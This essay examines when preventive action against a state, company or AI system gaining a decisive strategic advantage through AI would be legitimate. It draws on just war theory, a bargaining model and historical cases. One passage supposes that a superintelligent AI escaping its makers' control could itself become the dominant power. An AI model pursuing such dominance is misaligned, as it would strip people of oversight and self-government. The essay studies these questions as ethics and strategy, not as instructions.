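# Preventive action against an actor gaining dominant AI capability: when it would be legitimate

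## The question and its basic terms

Preventive action against an actor gaining dominant AI capability means any step that others take to stop a state, company or AI system from acquiring power that no one can resist. Such steps range from court orders to military strikes. States have often fought to preserve a balance of power, meaning a distribution in which no state can impose its will on all the others, and theorists disagree about whether a state may attack a rival merely because the rival is growing too strong. AI has revived this older dispute because some researchers expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and think that whoever builds it first might permanently end the balance of power.

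In a hypothetical case, a developer in state A appears to be months away from an AI system that would let A overrule every rival. A has made no threats or demands and moved no troops, and its officials say, perhaps sincerely, that they want the system for medicine and economic growth. State B, which only partly trusts its intelligence reports, must decide whether to act now or wait to see what A does with the system. If B acts now, it harms a state that has done it no wrong, but if it waits, it may be unable to resist a later wrong.

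According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, some leaders facing such a prospect might turn to preventive action. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest add that a rival might strike even if AI could never deliver such power, as long as the rival believed it could.

### Prevention and pre-emption

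A state attacks pre-emptively when it strikes an enemy that is about to attack. It attacks preventively when it uses force to stop a danger that may arise later, with no attack under way or about to begin.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer described anticipation as a spectrum. At one end is reflex, as when a gunner fires at bombers that have already crossed the border. A little further along is pre-emption, as when a state attacks an army that has massed at the frontier with orders to march. Prevention is further still, and ranges from destroying a factory that has not yet produced a weapon to, at the far end, crippling a neighbour because its economy is growing faster. Further along the spectrum, the evidence of hostile intent is usually thinner and the attacker has more time to try something else.

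B's case is preventive, because building an AI system is not an attack. It may look closer to pre-emption than that, since the system is only months away and B's last chance to act may come long before any attack does. But what is near is a capability. A could finish the system and never turn it on anyone, and nothing in the case so far tells B whether it will. (Walzer's own test for striking first, which he calls sufficient threat, requires manifest intent to injure and active preparation as well as a serious risk in waiting.)

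Other writers do not always use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" as defined above. Brian Orend's older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* entry, for instance, calls the American-led attack on Iraq in 2003 pre-emptive. By those definitions it was preventive, since no Iraqi attack was about to begin.

### What a decisive strategic advantage is

What A seems about to get is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its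 opponents. This narrower definition fits B's fear quite well, though strictly it means only that B cannot stop A, not that A can make B do anything.

Patell and Guest take a later definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, on which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get its way in every domain of power and can keep that position permanently. (Coates himself thinks that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to give a state this advantage.) Bostrom's definition doesn't require permanence. Suppose A could dictate terms to everyone for six months, after which B would catch up. A might well have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, if six months were long enough to conquer the world, but on the later definition it would not have one unless it used those months to stop B from catching up. Patell and Guest don't apply the later definition strictly, since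 they also discuss rivals who believe that an American decisive advantage would be temporary. The difference matters to B because it could try to wait out a temporary lead but would have no later chance to act against a permanent one. In what follows, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to secure its aims against all rivals and to keep that position.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals subject to one state's will, from lesser "superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. These superweapons would give sweeping advantages, but the victim would keep a working nuclear deterrent. A and B's case concerns a strategic monopoly.

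Dominance is a position of power that others can no longer resist, whether or not the holder ever uses it against them. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for undermining another country's survival through a decisive advantage. A could be dominant for a century without trampling anyone, and much of the moral argument depends on whether B would still have a complaint.

### Who might hold it, and what others might do

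In the case, the holder is state A, but a holder need not be a state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the argument that a non-state actor could take over the world by reaching superintelligence first. They add that the holder could be the AI itself. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, it might end up at the top of the hierarchy its makers had hoped to lead.

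The actor could also be a small group inside a state or a company. Grace's summary follows Bostrom in distinguishing the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. A commenter on her summary suggests that the Manhattan Project might have given its owner control of the world if the United States had attacked Soviet cities with its first atomic bombs. Grace finds this plausible for the country but thinks any small group within the project would have struggled to do the same. Whether AI would make it easier depends partly on how many people the group needs to obey its orders. Bostrom lists AI solutions to "loyalty issues" among the things that could widen the gap between a leader and its rivals.

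There may also be no single actor with a decisive advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity, but no one would have a decisive advantage if different parties controlled different copies. Control of most technologies has been divided in this way.

B may be unable to tell these possibilities apart. The developer in A could be a private company with no military ties, but Patell and Guest give three reasons why this might not reassure B: A's government could buy the capability, it could draw closer to the company later, or B could wrongly believe the two are linked. They cite research on how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from the Alphabet subsidiary DeepMind. The military researchers consistently treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

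Others could check the project by means ranging from regulation to war. Within A, a regulator could refuse the developer a licence, a court could order it to stop, or the government could monitor the project and take it over. B has no such authority inside A, but it could negotiate a treaty, restrict exports of the chips that the project needs, impose sanctions, or try to keep pace with a project of its own. It could also steal the model, corrupt the training run with a cyberattack, cut the power to the data centre, launch airstrikes, or go to war. "Preventive action" covers this whole range, and "preventive attack" covers only the part that involves force. A cyberattack that ruins a training run but hurts nobody is hard to classify, because it is unclear whether it counts as force.

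A also has options. Patell and Guest propose that the leading state should demonstrate restraint by making it credible that it would not trample its rivals even if it could.

### What "legitimate" asks

One could treat B's problem as a matter of prudence alone. Patell and Guest model it as a game between a State A and a State B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and B doesn't know which; it assigns probability π to restraint. If B starts a preventive conflict, each side loses c. If B holds back and an aggressive A exploits its advantage, B loses V, which is larger than c. If A refrains, B loses nothing. The paper goes on to ask what signals A could send. Suppose, though, that A sends none, and that an aggressive A would certainly exploit its advantage while a restrained one would not. Then waiting costs B an expected (1 − π)V, and attacking costs it c, so B does better to attack whenever

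1 − π > c / V.

If B thinks that being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, a probability of aggression just above 10% is enough to favour attack. The model assumes that A will get its advantage and that an attack would prevent it, so the real threshold is harder to reach. Patell and Guest stress that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is on track to get one, and whether the leader would want to abuse it. If B gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of being trampled is 12.5%. That still favours attack if being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, but not if it is five times as bad.

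None of this establishes whether an attack by B would be legitimate, because the inequality includes only what B stands to lose. Deaths in A count only as part of A's loss, which B has no reason to care about in the model. It also makes no difference in the model that A has done nothing wrong.

Calling an act "legitimate" can mean that it is morally permissible, that it is lawful, or that the actor has the authority to do it. An act can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A regulator in A that revokes the developer's licence may act lawfully and with authority but still wrongly, for example because a competitor bribed it. The UN Security Council could authorise a strike whose death toll no good result would justify. A group of hackers who disable the data centre might prevent a catastrophe, but nobody appointed them to decide for everyone else. In the newer *War* entry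 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar also asks what one ought to do, all things considered, when law and morality conflict, a question he thinks philosophers of war have neglected.

For the moral question, the usual starting point is just war theory, the tradition that tries to justify some wars while limiting all of them. Its criteria for resorting to war are these:

- Just cause: the war must aim to avert the right kind of wrong, which for most modern theorists means aggression, the use of armed force in violation of someone's basic rights.
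- Right authority: the body entitled to decide on war must make the decision, by the proper process and in public.
- Last resort: no less harmful way of achieving the just cause may remain.
- Proportionality: the good that the war achieves must outweigh the harm that it does, including harm to the enemy and to third parties.
- Prospect of success: the war must be sufficiently likely to achieve its aim.

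Most lists add right intention, which means the state must be fighting for the just cause and not using it as an excuse.

B struggles to meet the first criterion because A has not used force against anyone. Orend describes the tradition as severely split over whether a state must wait for aggression to happen. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria said that it must, because it would be absurd to punish an offence no one has yet committed. Others, including Walzer, allow exceptions under strict conditions. Covert sabotage, probably B's most tempting option, is also hard to reconcile with the public decision that the authority criterion requires.

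Orend holds that a war is unjustified unless it meets every criterion on the list. Lazar thinks that only proportionality and last resort, which he calls necessity, are strictly required. A war could fail the others badly and still be permissible as the least awful option available. Proportionality compares the war with doing nothing, and necessity compares it with all the alternatives. Since nobody knows the results in advance, a state has to weigh each harm by its probability and allow for the chance that the threat never materialises. The other criteria still matter for Lazar because they help determine what counts as a good or a harm, and how much weight it carries. His reading could permit B to strike in more cases than Orend's, but B would have to show that a strike is better than a treaty, export controls or waiting, not just that A is dangerous.

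### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

How soon anyone could face B's choice depends partly on whether AI can speed up the development of its successors. Bostrom argues, in Grace's summary, that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and that faster progress turns the same head start into a larger gap in capability. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk and spent 11 weeks examining the American developer Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported in November 2026 that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. At that rate, a six-month lead is worth about eleven months of progress at the old pace. The 1.9 figure is uncertain, however.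 Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, on tasks that are easy to measure, and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The companies' own statements support the same conclusion, with reservations. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its threshold of two years' progress in one. By November it said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself and had not seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Also in November, OpenAI gave one of its models its first "High" rating for self-improvement, Way Into AI reported in *What mattered · week 47* (2026), cautioning that most of the evidence still comes from the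 laboratories. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human involvement, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026). METR found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck over the next year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise says in its *Technical primer* of 30 November that people still set the research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

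## The balance-of-power argument and Walzer's answer to it

According to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in *The Elements of Politics*, the general view in eighteenth-century Europe seems to have been that a state could properly fight merely to stop a neighbour from becoming formidable and to keep the balance of power. B's ministers could therefore have gone to war with A without much embarrassment. The jurists and philosophers who had studied the question disagreed more, and between them held most of the positions that B could take today.

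### Fear as a cause of war

The Italian jurist Alberico Gentili defended the permissive view in *De iure belli* (1598). He thought that a state could fight for its future safety before anyone had attacked it, and that it was better to keep a neighbour from growing too strong than to look for a remedy afterwards. But he required a well-founded fear, not just a suspicion.

The English statesman Francis Bacon held a similar view. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, quotes his advice that rulers watch for any neighbour that might "overgrow", through territory, trade or other means, and become better able to harm them. Some of the Schoolmen, the theologians of the medieval universities, had argued that a just war needed an earlier injury or provocation. Bacon disagreed and thought that "a just fear of an imminent danger" was cause enough, even if the danger was not hours or days away. As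 Walzer reads him, a ruler may fight as soon as the balance of power seems likely to shift, whatever the neighbour has said or done, because a prudent ruler assumes that the neighbour means harm.

Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise helped to found modern international law, disagreed. In *Defense of Person and Property*, his chapter on self-defence, he denies that a state may lawfully attack another solely because the other is growing more powerful. Much of the chapter is about individuals. Grotius allows a man to kill an assailant who seizes a weapon with the apparent intention of killing him, without waiting for the blow. But the danger must be immediate, and he thinks people who believe any degree of fear justifies killing are mistaken and mislead others. In his view, even someone who discovers that an enemy is certainly plotting to poison him has no right to kill the plotter,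 because now that he knows of the danger he can probably prevent it in some other way, usually through the courts.

Grotius derives the right to kill in self-defense from self-preservation, not from the attacker's fault, so a man may kill a sleepwalker or a madman who is about to kill him. On this account, A is protected because nothing it is doing puts B in immediate danger. Its good intentions would not protect it if its system were about to destroy B.

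### Vattel's middle position

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in the 1750s, sought a middle position between these views. He thought that a state that grows through good government is only doing its duty, and that a ruler who gains a province by inheritance or free election injures nobody. But he also argued that powerful states have seldom failed to oppress their neighbours when they could get away with it, and that a neighbour that waits for proof may lose the means to resist.

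Vattel argued that a state's power threatens no one unless the state also has the will to misuse it. But once a state has shown injustice, greed, pride or a desire to rule others, its neighbours may treat it as suspect. If it is then about to become much more powerful, they may demand guarantees, and if it hesitates to give them, they may stop it by force.

How strong the signs must be depends on what is at stake. Vattel says that the right to avert a danger grows with both the probability of the evil and its size. This is close to the (1 − π)V in the calculation based on Patell and Guest's model, except that Vattel makes it part of a moral rule and first requires some sign of bad character. He thinks that the threatened state should wait until it is certain if it could bear the loss, but that its precautions can hardly go too far if its survival is at stake. He compares a state in that position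 to a man in a forest who sees a stranger level a musket at him and need not wait to be sure that the stranger will fire.

One might argue on A's behalf that the musket example doesn't help B's case very much, because pointing a musket at someone is already a threatening act and has few innocent explanations, while training a model for medicine and economic growth isn't aimed at anybody.

Under Vattel's rule, B could still ask for guarantees before fighting. It could ask A to admit inspectors to the data centre, cap the training run or share the finished system. If A had invaded a neighbour in living memory and refused all of these, the rule would probably allow B to use force. If A had a clean record, the rule would not allow force, and B would have to rely on means that Vattel considered lawful at all times. Weaker states could form an alliance or grant one another trading advantages that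 they withheld from the state they feared. Export controls on chips resemble the withholding of such advantages. Patell and Guest propose that the leading state demonstrate restraint, which amounts to A offering guarantees before anyone demands them.

### The War of the Spanish Succession

Vattel fitted his criteria to the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the king of Spain, the last of his line, was dying, and the throne was offered to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had pursued an openly expansionist foreign policy for years, and he now refused to bar Anjou from the French succession, so one king might someday rule both countries. An alliance led by Britain went to war to prevent what it took to be his plan to dominate Europe.

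All of Vattel's conditions seem to hold here. Louis had a bad record, his family was about to gain enormously, and he refused a guarantee. Yet Vattel concluded that the allies' policy had been "too suspicious". Anjou kept the Spanish throne in spite of the allies, and Europe did not fall under French rule.

Walzer thinks the allies misread the evidence. Spain had invited Anjou for its own reasons, and Jonathan Swift, who wrote a pamphlet against the war, asked whether France and Spain did not each have their own maxims of policy. Louis's refusal to make promises about the distant future showed at most what he hoped for. If the new king had brought Spain closer to France, Britain could have moved closer to Austria and then reassessed Louis's intentions.

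This is a little hard on the allies. The peace of 1713 did include Anjou's renunciation of the French throne, the guarantee Louis had withheld, and nobody can be sure the crowns would have stayed apart without the war. But Swift's point held up well, since France and Spain were fighting each other by 1719.

B could easily make the same mistake about A's developer. The Chinese military researchers whom Patell and Guest discuss treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, much as the allies treated Spain as an extension of France. The link could be real in both cases, but an observer who assumes it from the start will also see it where it doesn't exist.

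### Walzer's two premises, and Burke's reply

Walzer defines a preventive war as one fought to maintain the balance of power, by stopping what people think is an even distribution of power from "shifting into a relation of dominance and inferiority". This is narrower than the definition of preventive attack given earlier, but it fits B's case exactly. He adds that statesmen measure the danger in such a war against an idea of how power ought to be distributed, not by the immediate security of anyone's borders.

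He then reduces the case for preventive war to two premises:

1. The balance of power really does preserve the liberties of the states within it, and perhaps the happiness of their people, so it is worth defending even at some cost.
2. Fighting early, before the balance tips decisively, greatly reduces the cost of defending it. Waiting does not avoid war, unless the state is willing to give up its liberty. It only means a larger war at worse odds.

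The first premise is about liberty and not about peace. British statesmen of the eighteenth century recognised, according to Walzer, that a badly unbalanced system would probably be more peaceful. They fought anyway because they feared what David Hume called "universal monarchy". So it would be no answer to B that a world under A might be calm and prosperous, since the classical argument already allows for that. B's complaint would be that it no longer governed itself. (Kant thought that a neighbour's menacing power could give others a right to act even before it was used.)

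Edmund Burke wrote in 1760 that the balance of power had preserved Europe's liberty but not the peace its inventors had also promised, and that it had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars". Walzer replies that the wars could easily be counted, and that whether they were fruitless depends on how much liberty they saved. But he turns Burke's complaint into a third proposition, that accepting the first two is itself harmful. States gain and lose power all the time, so a state that believed both propositions would always have a reason to fight someone. It would do better to follow a simple rule and wait until a rival used its new strength in an overbearing way.

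Walzer finds this plausible too, but he points out that nobody has shown by calculation that the simple rule is best. That would require knowing how every war would have turned out, including the ones that states chose not to fight. The argument from consequences is therefore unsettled on both sides, and he does not rely on it.

### Killing people who have threatened no one

Walzer's own objection starts from what a threat is. Bacon's prudent ruler assumes that his neighbours mean harm. Walzer calls this assumption cynical and says that nobody does or could live by it. People have to judge one another's intentions, so they need to agree on which acts count as evidence of malice. Being afraid of someone isn't the same as being threatened by him. Walzer adopts the dictionary sense of a threat as an offer or declaration of injury, so someone must be making it.

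Walzer also asks what gives a state the right to kill. If an enemy army is poised to attack, its soldiers are the instruments of an aggressive purpose, and killing them is at least morally intelligible. In a preventive war, the soldiers may never have become dangerous. They were training, patrolling and standing guard, as soldiers of every country are entitled to do. The argument from the two premises reduces a declaration of war to one more adjustment of policy and leaves out the question of whether these soldiers may be killed. He adds that it also leaves out the attacker's own dead, and he wonders whether anyone counted how many British soldiers came home from the Spanish war.

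If B bombed the data centre in A, the dead might be technicians, guards and the crew of a nearby air-defence battery. None of them has threatened B. (Whether the people building the system could lose their protection through what they are building is a separate matter, about individual liability.)

An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, disputes that prevention is wrong in principle. It argues that pre-emptive war is more legitimate than preventive war only because the evidence for it is usually better. A state that can see enemy preparations has more reason to expect an attack than a state acting on a guess about the distant future. On this view, the two kinds of war would not differ morally if the evidence were equal.

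Suppose that B's analysts have an excellent record and put the chance that A will conquer B at 95%. They base this on the structure of A's government and the incentives it will face, not on anything A has said or done. If only the weight of evidence matters, B may have enough to justify a strike. On Walzer's account, B still has no right to strike, because nobody in A has yet done anything to which killing them would be a response. Both answers have reasonable appeal. In practice, the 95% estimate would be very hard to trust, and a successful attack would make it impossible to check. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a survey of American practice, points out that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was ever real.

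### Sufficient threat

Having rejected preventive war, Walzer does not go all the way back to the last moment before an attack. He thinks that international lawyers set the limit too late when they allow a first strike only if the need is instant and leaves no time to deliberate. States often have days or weeks in which to deliberate, and people sympathise with a potential victim before its situation is that desperate. He puts the line at "sufficient threat", which has three parts:

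- a manifest intent to injure;
- enough active preparation to make that intent a positive danger;
- circumstances in which any course except fighting, including delay, would make the danger much worse.

Walzer excludes several things that frightened governments often cite as threats. Provocations and insults do not count, and neither does boastful ranting by political leaders unless they also take some material step towards causing injury. The military preparation typical of an arms race counts only if it breaks a limit the parties have formally or tacitly agreed on. Even small acts of violence may not be enough, since a state sometimes uses them to keep a quarrel within bounds. Troop movements, alliances, mobilisations and blockades may or may not count, depending on the context.

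Walzer contrasts his criteria with Vattel's. Vattel looked at past signs of greed and ambition, an increase in power, and a refusal to give future guarantees. Walzer instead requires current and particular signs of greed and ambition, actual preparation for war, and a danger that is growing now.

### The Six Day War

Walzer's main example is the Israeli attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In mid-May, Soviet officials circulated reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. UN observers almost immediately confirmed that the reports were false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began a large build-up in the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the UN force from the Sinai and Gaza. On 22 May President Nasser announced the closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel had said for years that it would treat such a closure as a cause of war. On 29 May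 Nasser declared that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. The next day Jordan agreed to place its army under Egyptian command in the event of war. Syria had already made a similar arrangement. Iraq joined on 4 June, and Israel attacked the next day.

Surprisingly, Walzer does not think Egypt was about to attack. Israel later published captured Egyptian plans for an invasion of the Negev, but he thinks these were probably for a counter-attack or a later first strike. Nasser would almost certainly have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without a war.

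Walzer defends Israel's strike partly on military grounds. Egypt could keep its large army of long-serving regulars in the Sinai indefinitely. Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long. Diplomacy was making no progress because the Western powers were unwilling to put pressure on Egypt. Walzer argues that if Israel had accepted the new situation, it would have been open to attack at any time, which is much worse than an unfavourable shift in the balance of power.

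The rest of Walzer's answer is about intent. Israelis were very frightened in those weeks, and the authorities dug thousands of graves in the military cemeteries. Walzer does not think fear alone gives anyone the right to strike first. Israel's fear was "just" in Bacon's sense because the country was really in danger and Nasser meant to put it there. He had often said so, and Walzer adds that Nasser's military moves served no other, more limited goal.

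This last claim is hard to reconcile with the concession about the Straits. Closing them and keeping an army on the border, without fighting, looks like such a limited goal. Judging from what Walzer says about the erosion of Israel's security, I suspect he would reply that this victory was itself a way of putting Israel in danger. But then "intent to injure" becomes rather broad, because it covers an intention to make another state permanently vulnerable even without a plan to attack it.

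Walzer generalizes from this case that states may use military force when faced with threats of war whenever failing to do so would seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence. He argues that they may act earlier than a private person could because they have no police to call. He adds that measures short of war are preferable whenever they offer a similar chance of success.

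### The test applied to A and B

The classical writers mostly watched for conquests, marriages and inheritances. In *The Rules on Preventive Force*, Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, describes a school of thought which holds that power now depends on technology rather than territory. A can shift the balance without moving a soldier, which affects each part of Walzer's test.

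Manifest intent to injure is missing. A's officials say they want the system for medicine and growth, and they have threatened no one. If a minister in A also gave speeches about winning the AI race and leading the world for a century, Walzer would probably regard these as boasting unless A did something material to back them up. An order to A's armed forces to prepare to use the system against B's missile submarines would be quite different.

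Active preparation is also missing, although this is less obvious. Walzer means preparation that turns a hostile intention into a danger, and A has no such intention. A cluster of chips also has thousands of uses, whereas an army in the Sinai has few apart from fighting or threatening to fight. At worst, A's training run looks like the ordinary preparation of an arms race, which Walzer does not count unless it breaks an agreed limit.

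That exception could matter a great deal. If A and B had both accepted a ceiling on the size of training runs and A secretly exceeded it, B would have current and particular evidence about A's intentions that it otherwise lacks. The breach would not prove that A meant harm, since A might have cheated for commercial reasons, but it would be much better evidence than capability alone. So an agreement on limits would be useful to B even if B doubted that A would keep it.

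The third part, the risk in waiting, is present if B's fears about the technology are correct. B may be worse off than Israel was. If Israel had waited, it could still have fought a hostile army, though under bad conditions, whereas B might have no useful way to fight once A had a decisive strategic advantage.

Meeting only one of the three parts of Walzer's test does not justify an attack. A rival that only trains a more capable model, however capable, does not meet the first two parts, so attacking it would be preventive and wrong.

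### Whether irreversibility changes the result

Someone arguing for B should object that a permanent advantage makes the second premise stronger than it was in its old form, which compared an early war with a later and bigger one. Let *c* be B's loss from war now, *L* its loss from a late war, and *p* the probability that A turns on B once A is stronger. If B can still fight late, and fighting early would prevent the danger, then fighting early has the lower expected loss only if *p* > *c*/*L*. If A's advantage is permanent, B can't fight later, so *V*, the loss from being trampled, replaces *L*, as in the earlier calculation. If B would lose 10 from war now, 25 from a late war and 100 from being trampled, the threshold for *p* falls from 40% to 10%.

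Some of Walzer's practical advice also works only if a shift in power can be reversed. Britain could ally with Austria and judge Louis again in a few years. In a 2004 talk on his book *Arguing About War*, Walzer similarly said that a state whose rival is developing new technologies can develop them too. This is good advice as long as catching up is possible. If A's systems are speeding up A's own research, a rival that starts late may fall further behind every month.

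Burke's reply is also weaker here, because a rule against irreversible dominance might apply only once, whereas a rule against all growth in power would justify war constantly. But the reply keeps some force, because B has to apply the rule before it knows whether the lead is irreversible, and each new generation of models could look like the last chance to act. If B attacks whenever it sees a 10% chance of being trampled, and its estimates are accurate, then on average nine out of ten of its wars will be against states that were never going to trample it.

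The threshold also depends on *c*, which B will be tempted to underestimate. Walzer says in the preface he added in 2006 that leaders are not morally allowed to be optimistic about a war's costs, given the risks they impose on other people. If A has nuclear weapons, a realistic *c* might be 80 rather than 10, and B would then need to be more than 80% sure.

None of this answers Walzer's own objection, because he did not base his rejection of preventive war on a calculation of its consequences. The guards and technicians in A have threatened no one, whether *V* is 25 or 100. Irreversibility strengthens the case for the third part of the test, which B could already satisfy, but does not help B satisfy the other two. Turning the test into a sliding scale, so that an extreme risk in waiting made up for weak evidence of intent, would more or less restore Vattel's rule. Vattel himself had doubts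 about what that rule had led to in the one case he designed it for.

B has a better argument in what Walzer says about Israel. He accepted that Egypt probably wasn't going to attack, and justified the Israeli strike partly because the alternative was to be open to attack at any time. B would be in that position if A succeeded. Walzer also writes that there are threats with which no nation can be expected to live, and being permanently at A's mercy is plausibly one of them. The difference is that Nasser was trying to make Israel vulnerable, while A may make B vulnerable as a side effect of trying to cure diseases. Most of that difference would disappear if A's government announced that it wanted the system so that no other state could ever refuse it anything. A would then be trying to make B vulnerable, and the training run would be preparation for it. I find it hard to see how Walzer could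 approve of the Israeli strike and rule out force by B in that case, if nothing less would work.

B would also struggle to justify a strike by appealing to what Walzer calls "supreme emergency". He allows, with great reluctance, that a political community facing destruction may override the rights of innocent people. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it feared defeat by the Nazis. B might argue that if survival can excuse that bombing, it can surely excuse a strike on a data centre. But Britain was already at war with an enemy whose intentions were clear, while B would be starting a war against a state whose intentions are in dispute.

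### Hendrickson's realist criticism

All of this assumes that leaders can apply the test honestly, which the political scientist David Hendrickson doubts (*In Defense of Realism*, 1997). He agrees with Walzer that an absolute ban on striking first is too restrictive. But he argues that the criteria for exceptions are so vague that the facts can always be adjusted to fit them. Each state will then be tempted to claim the exceptions for itself and deny them to others.

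Hendrickson considers a hostile state that acquires nuclear weapons when its enemies already have them. One can describe this as a mere increase in power, with defensive motives, or as actual preparation for war. One can treat it as a current sign of greed, or say that people are alarmed only because of the state's past behavior. Hendrickson thinks that the choice between these descriptions depends mostly on a prudential judgment of the danger, and little on moral criteria. He also reports that at a symposium in 1996 Walzer himself was not disposed to object morally to a preventive war against proliferation, although the discussion there was about Libya and did not involve nuclear weapons. The realists, who are supposed to be less scrupulous about war, were less keen on such attacks, partly because they had more confidence in nuclear deterrence.

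Hendrickson seems right that the test can't decide mixed cases by itself. If A's developer signs a contract with A's defence ministry, or A moves its data centre inside a military base, a hawk in B will call this preparation and a dove will call it procurement or physical security. The three parts of Walzer's test don't settle who is right. But vague criteria can still exclude clear cases. If A has made no threats and its system has no military role, the hawk has to invent evidence that the test is met, and other people can notice the invention.

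His point about special pleading is more awkward for B. The nuclear powers keep their own weapons and claim a right to stop other states from getting them. B may well be running its own AI project, which it regards as purely defensive. If B is entitled to attack A for being a few months ahead, then A is entitled to attack B as soon as B takes the lead, and a third state is entitled to attack both. B could escape the charge by offering to stop its own project on the terms it demands of A. If it won't, its aim is probably to dominate, or at least to make sure that it isn't the one dominated.

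### Iraq and force short of war

Walzer returned to prevention after the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which he opposed. In the 2006 preface he notes that the argument for the war was preventive but differed from the classical one. The American government claimed that Iraq's regime was inherently aggressive and murderous, and that this made its suspected weapons intolerable. A shift in the balance of power was not its main worry. Walzer replies that states may go to war over evil that others are doing, but not over evil that they are capable of doing or did in the past.

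Walzer opposed the Iraq war even though, as he said in 2004, he believed at the time that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He said he would have changed his mind if he had had good reason to believe that Saddam Hussein was actively cooperating with al-Qaeda and might be passing it weapons. The equivalent for A would be something like handing its model to a group that was already attacking B.

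Walzer also argued for continuing to contain Iraq instead of invading it. Since the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations and a US-led group of states had done this with an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. Walzer thinks that this system as a whole prevented both weapons development and mass murder, and so made the 2003 war unnecessary, although he said in 2004 that the embargo had hurt ordinary Iraqis without keeping weapons out. He wanted other states to share the work, because by 2003 the Americans were doing almost all of it and so could end it when they liked.

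Some of these measures were legally acts of war, since enforcing them meant stopping ships and bombing radar sites. Walzer nevertheless says that his arguments against preventive war do not apply to preventive force short of war, because it lacks war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". He calls for a separate theory of when such force is just, more permissive than just war theory but still protective of civilians.

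Walzer justifies preventive force short of war only against a brutal regime that has acted aggressively or murderously in the past and gives reason to think it might do so again. This condition is quite close to Vattel's demand for signs of bad character, which Walzer had thought too weak to justify a war. Iraq easily met it, having invaded Kuwait and massacred its own people. A cyberattack by B that ruined a training run and hurt nobody would be far less destructive than bombing Iraqi radar, and much easier to defend than an invasion. But if A has done nothing comparable to what Iraq did, B can't use Walzer's argument and would have to rely on guarantees, alliances and export controls.

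Even if A had a terrible record, B would be permitted to use force only as long as it stayed short of war. Iraq could do little to retaliate when American aircraft bombed its radar. If A had nuclear weapons and thought that its most important national project was under attack, it might retaliate in ways that Iraq could not. B would then be risking war, and limited force was supposed to be easier to justify because it avoided that risk.

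## Why fear of a rival's dominance can lead to war

Political scientists have tried to explain why governments sometimes attack rivals that have done them no wrong, even when both governments are rational, understand each other well and would rather avoid war. Their main explanation for preventive war is the commitment problem, which is that a rising power cannot bind itself not to exploit the strength it will have later. This does not justify preventive war, because the problem concerns only what the two states stand to gain or lose and arises even if the rising state is blameless.

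### A promise that nobody can enforce

War destroys some of what the two sides want. Suppose A and B both claim territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each expects to get 40 by fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war must show what stops the two sides from agreeing on such a division. B's expectation that A will be stronger next year doesn't explain a war by itself, because A doesn't want B to attack while A is still weak and so has every reason to offer B concessions now and later.

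Once A is stronger, it can demand that B concede a larger share, and B will accept because fighting would be even worse. A may promise today not to do this, but no court or police force can enforce that promise. B knows this, and knows that this year may be its last chance to fight on even terms.

In Fearon's account, B attacks because it expects a bad peace, whether or not it expects A to attack later. One of his examples is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of power over the price of oil. Another example is German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise never to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this promise would not have been credible, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give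 way to a stronger Russia, so Russia would have pressed its advantage whatever its wider aims were.

This can happen even if neither side is mistaken or malicious. Fearon assumes that A and B agree about their relative strength and that each knows exactly what the other wants. Better intelligence about A's character would therefore not remove B's reason to attack. That reason is also no evidence against A, and it can't establish the manifest intent to injure that Walzer's test requires.

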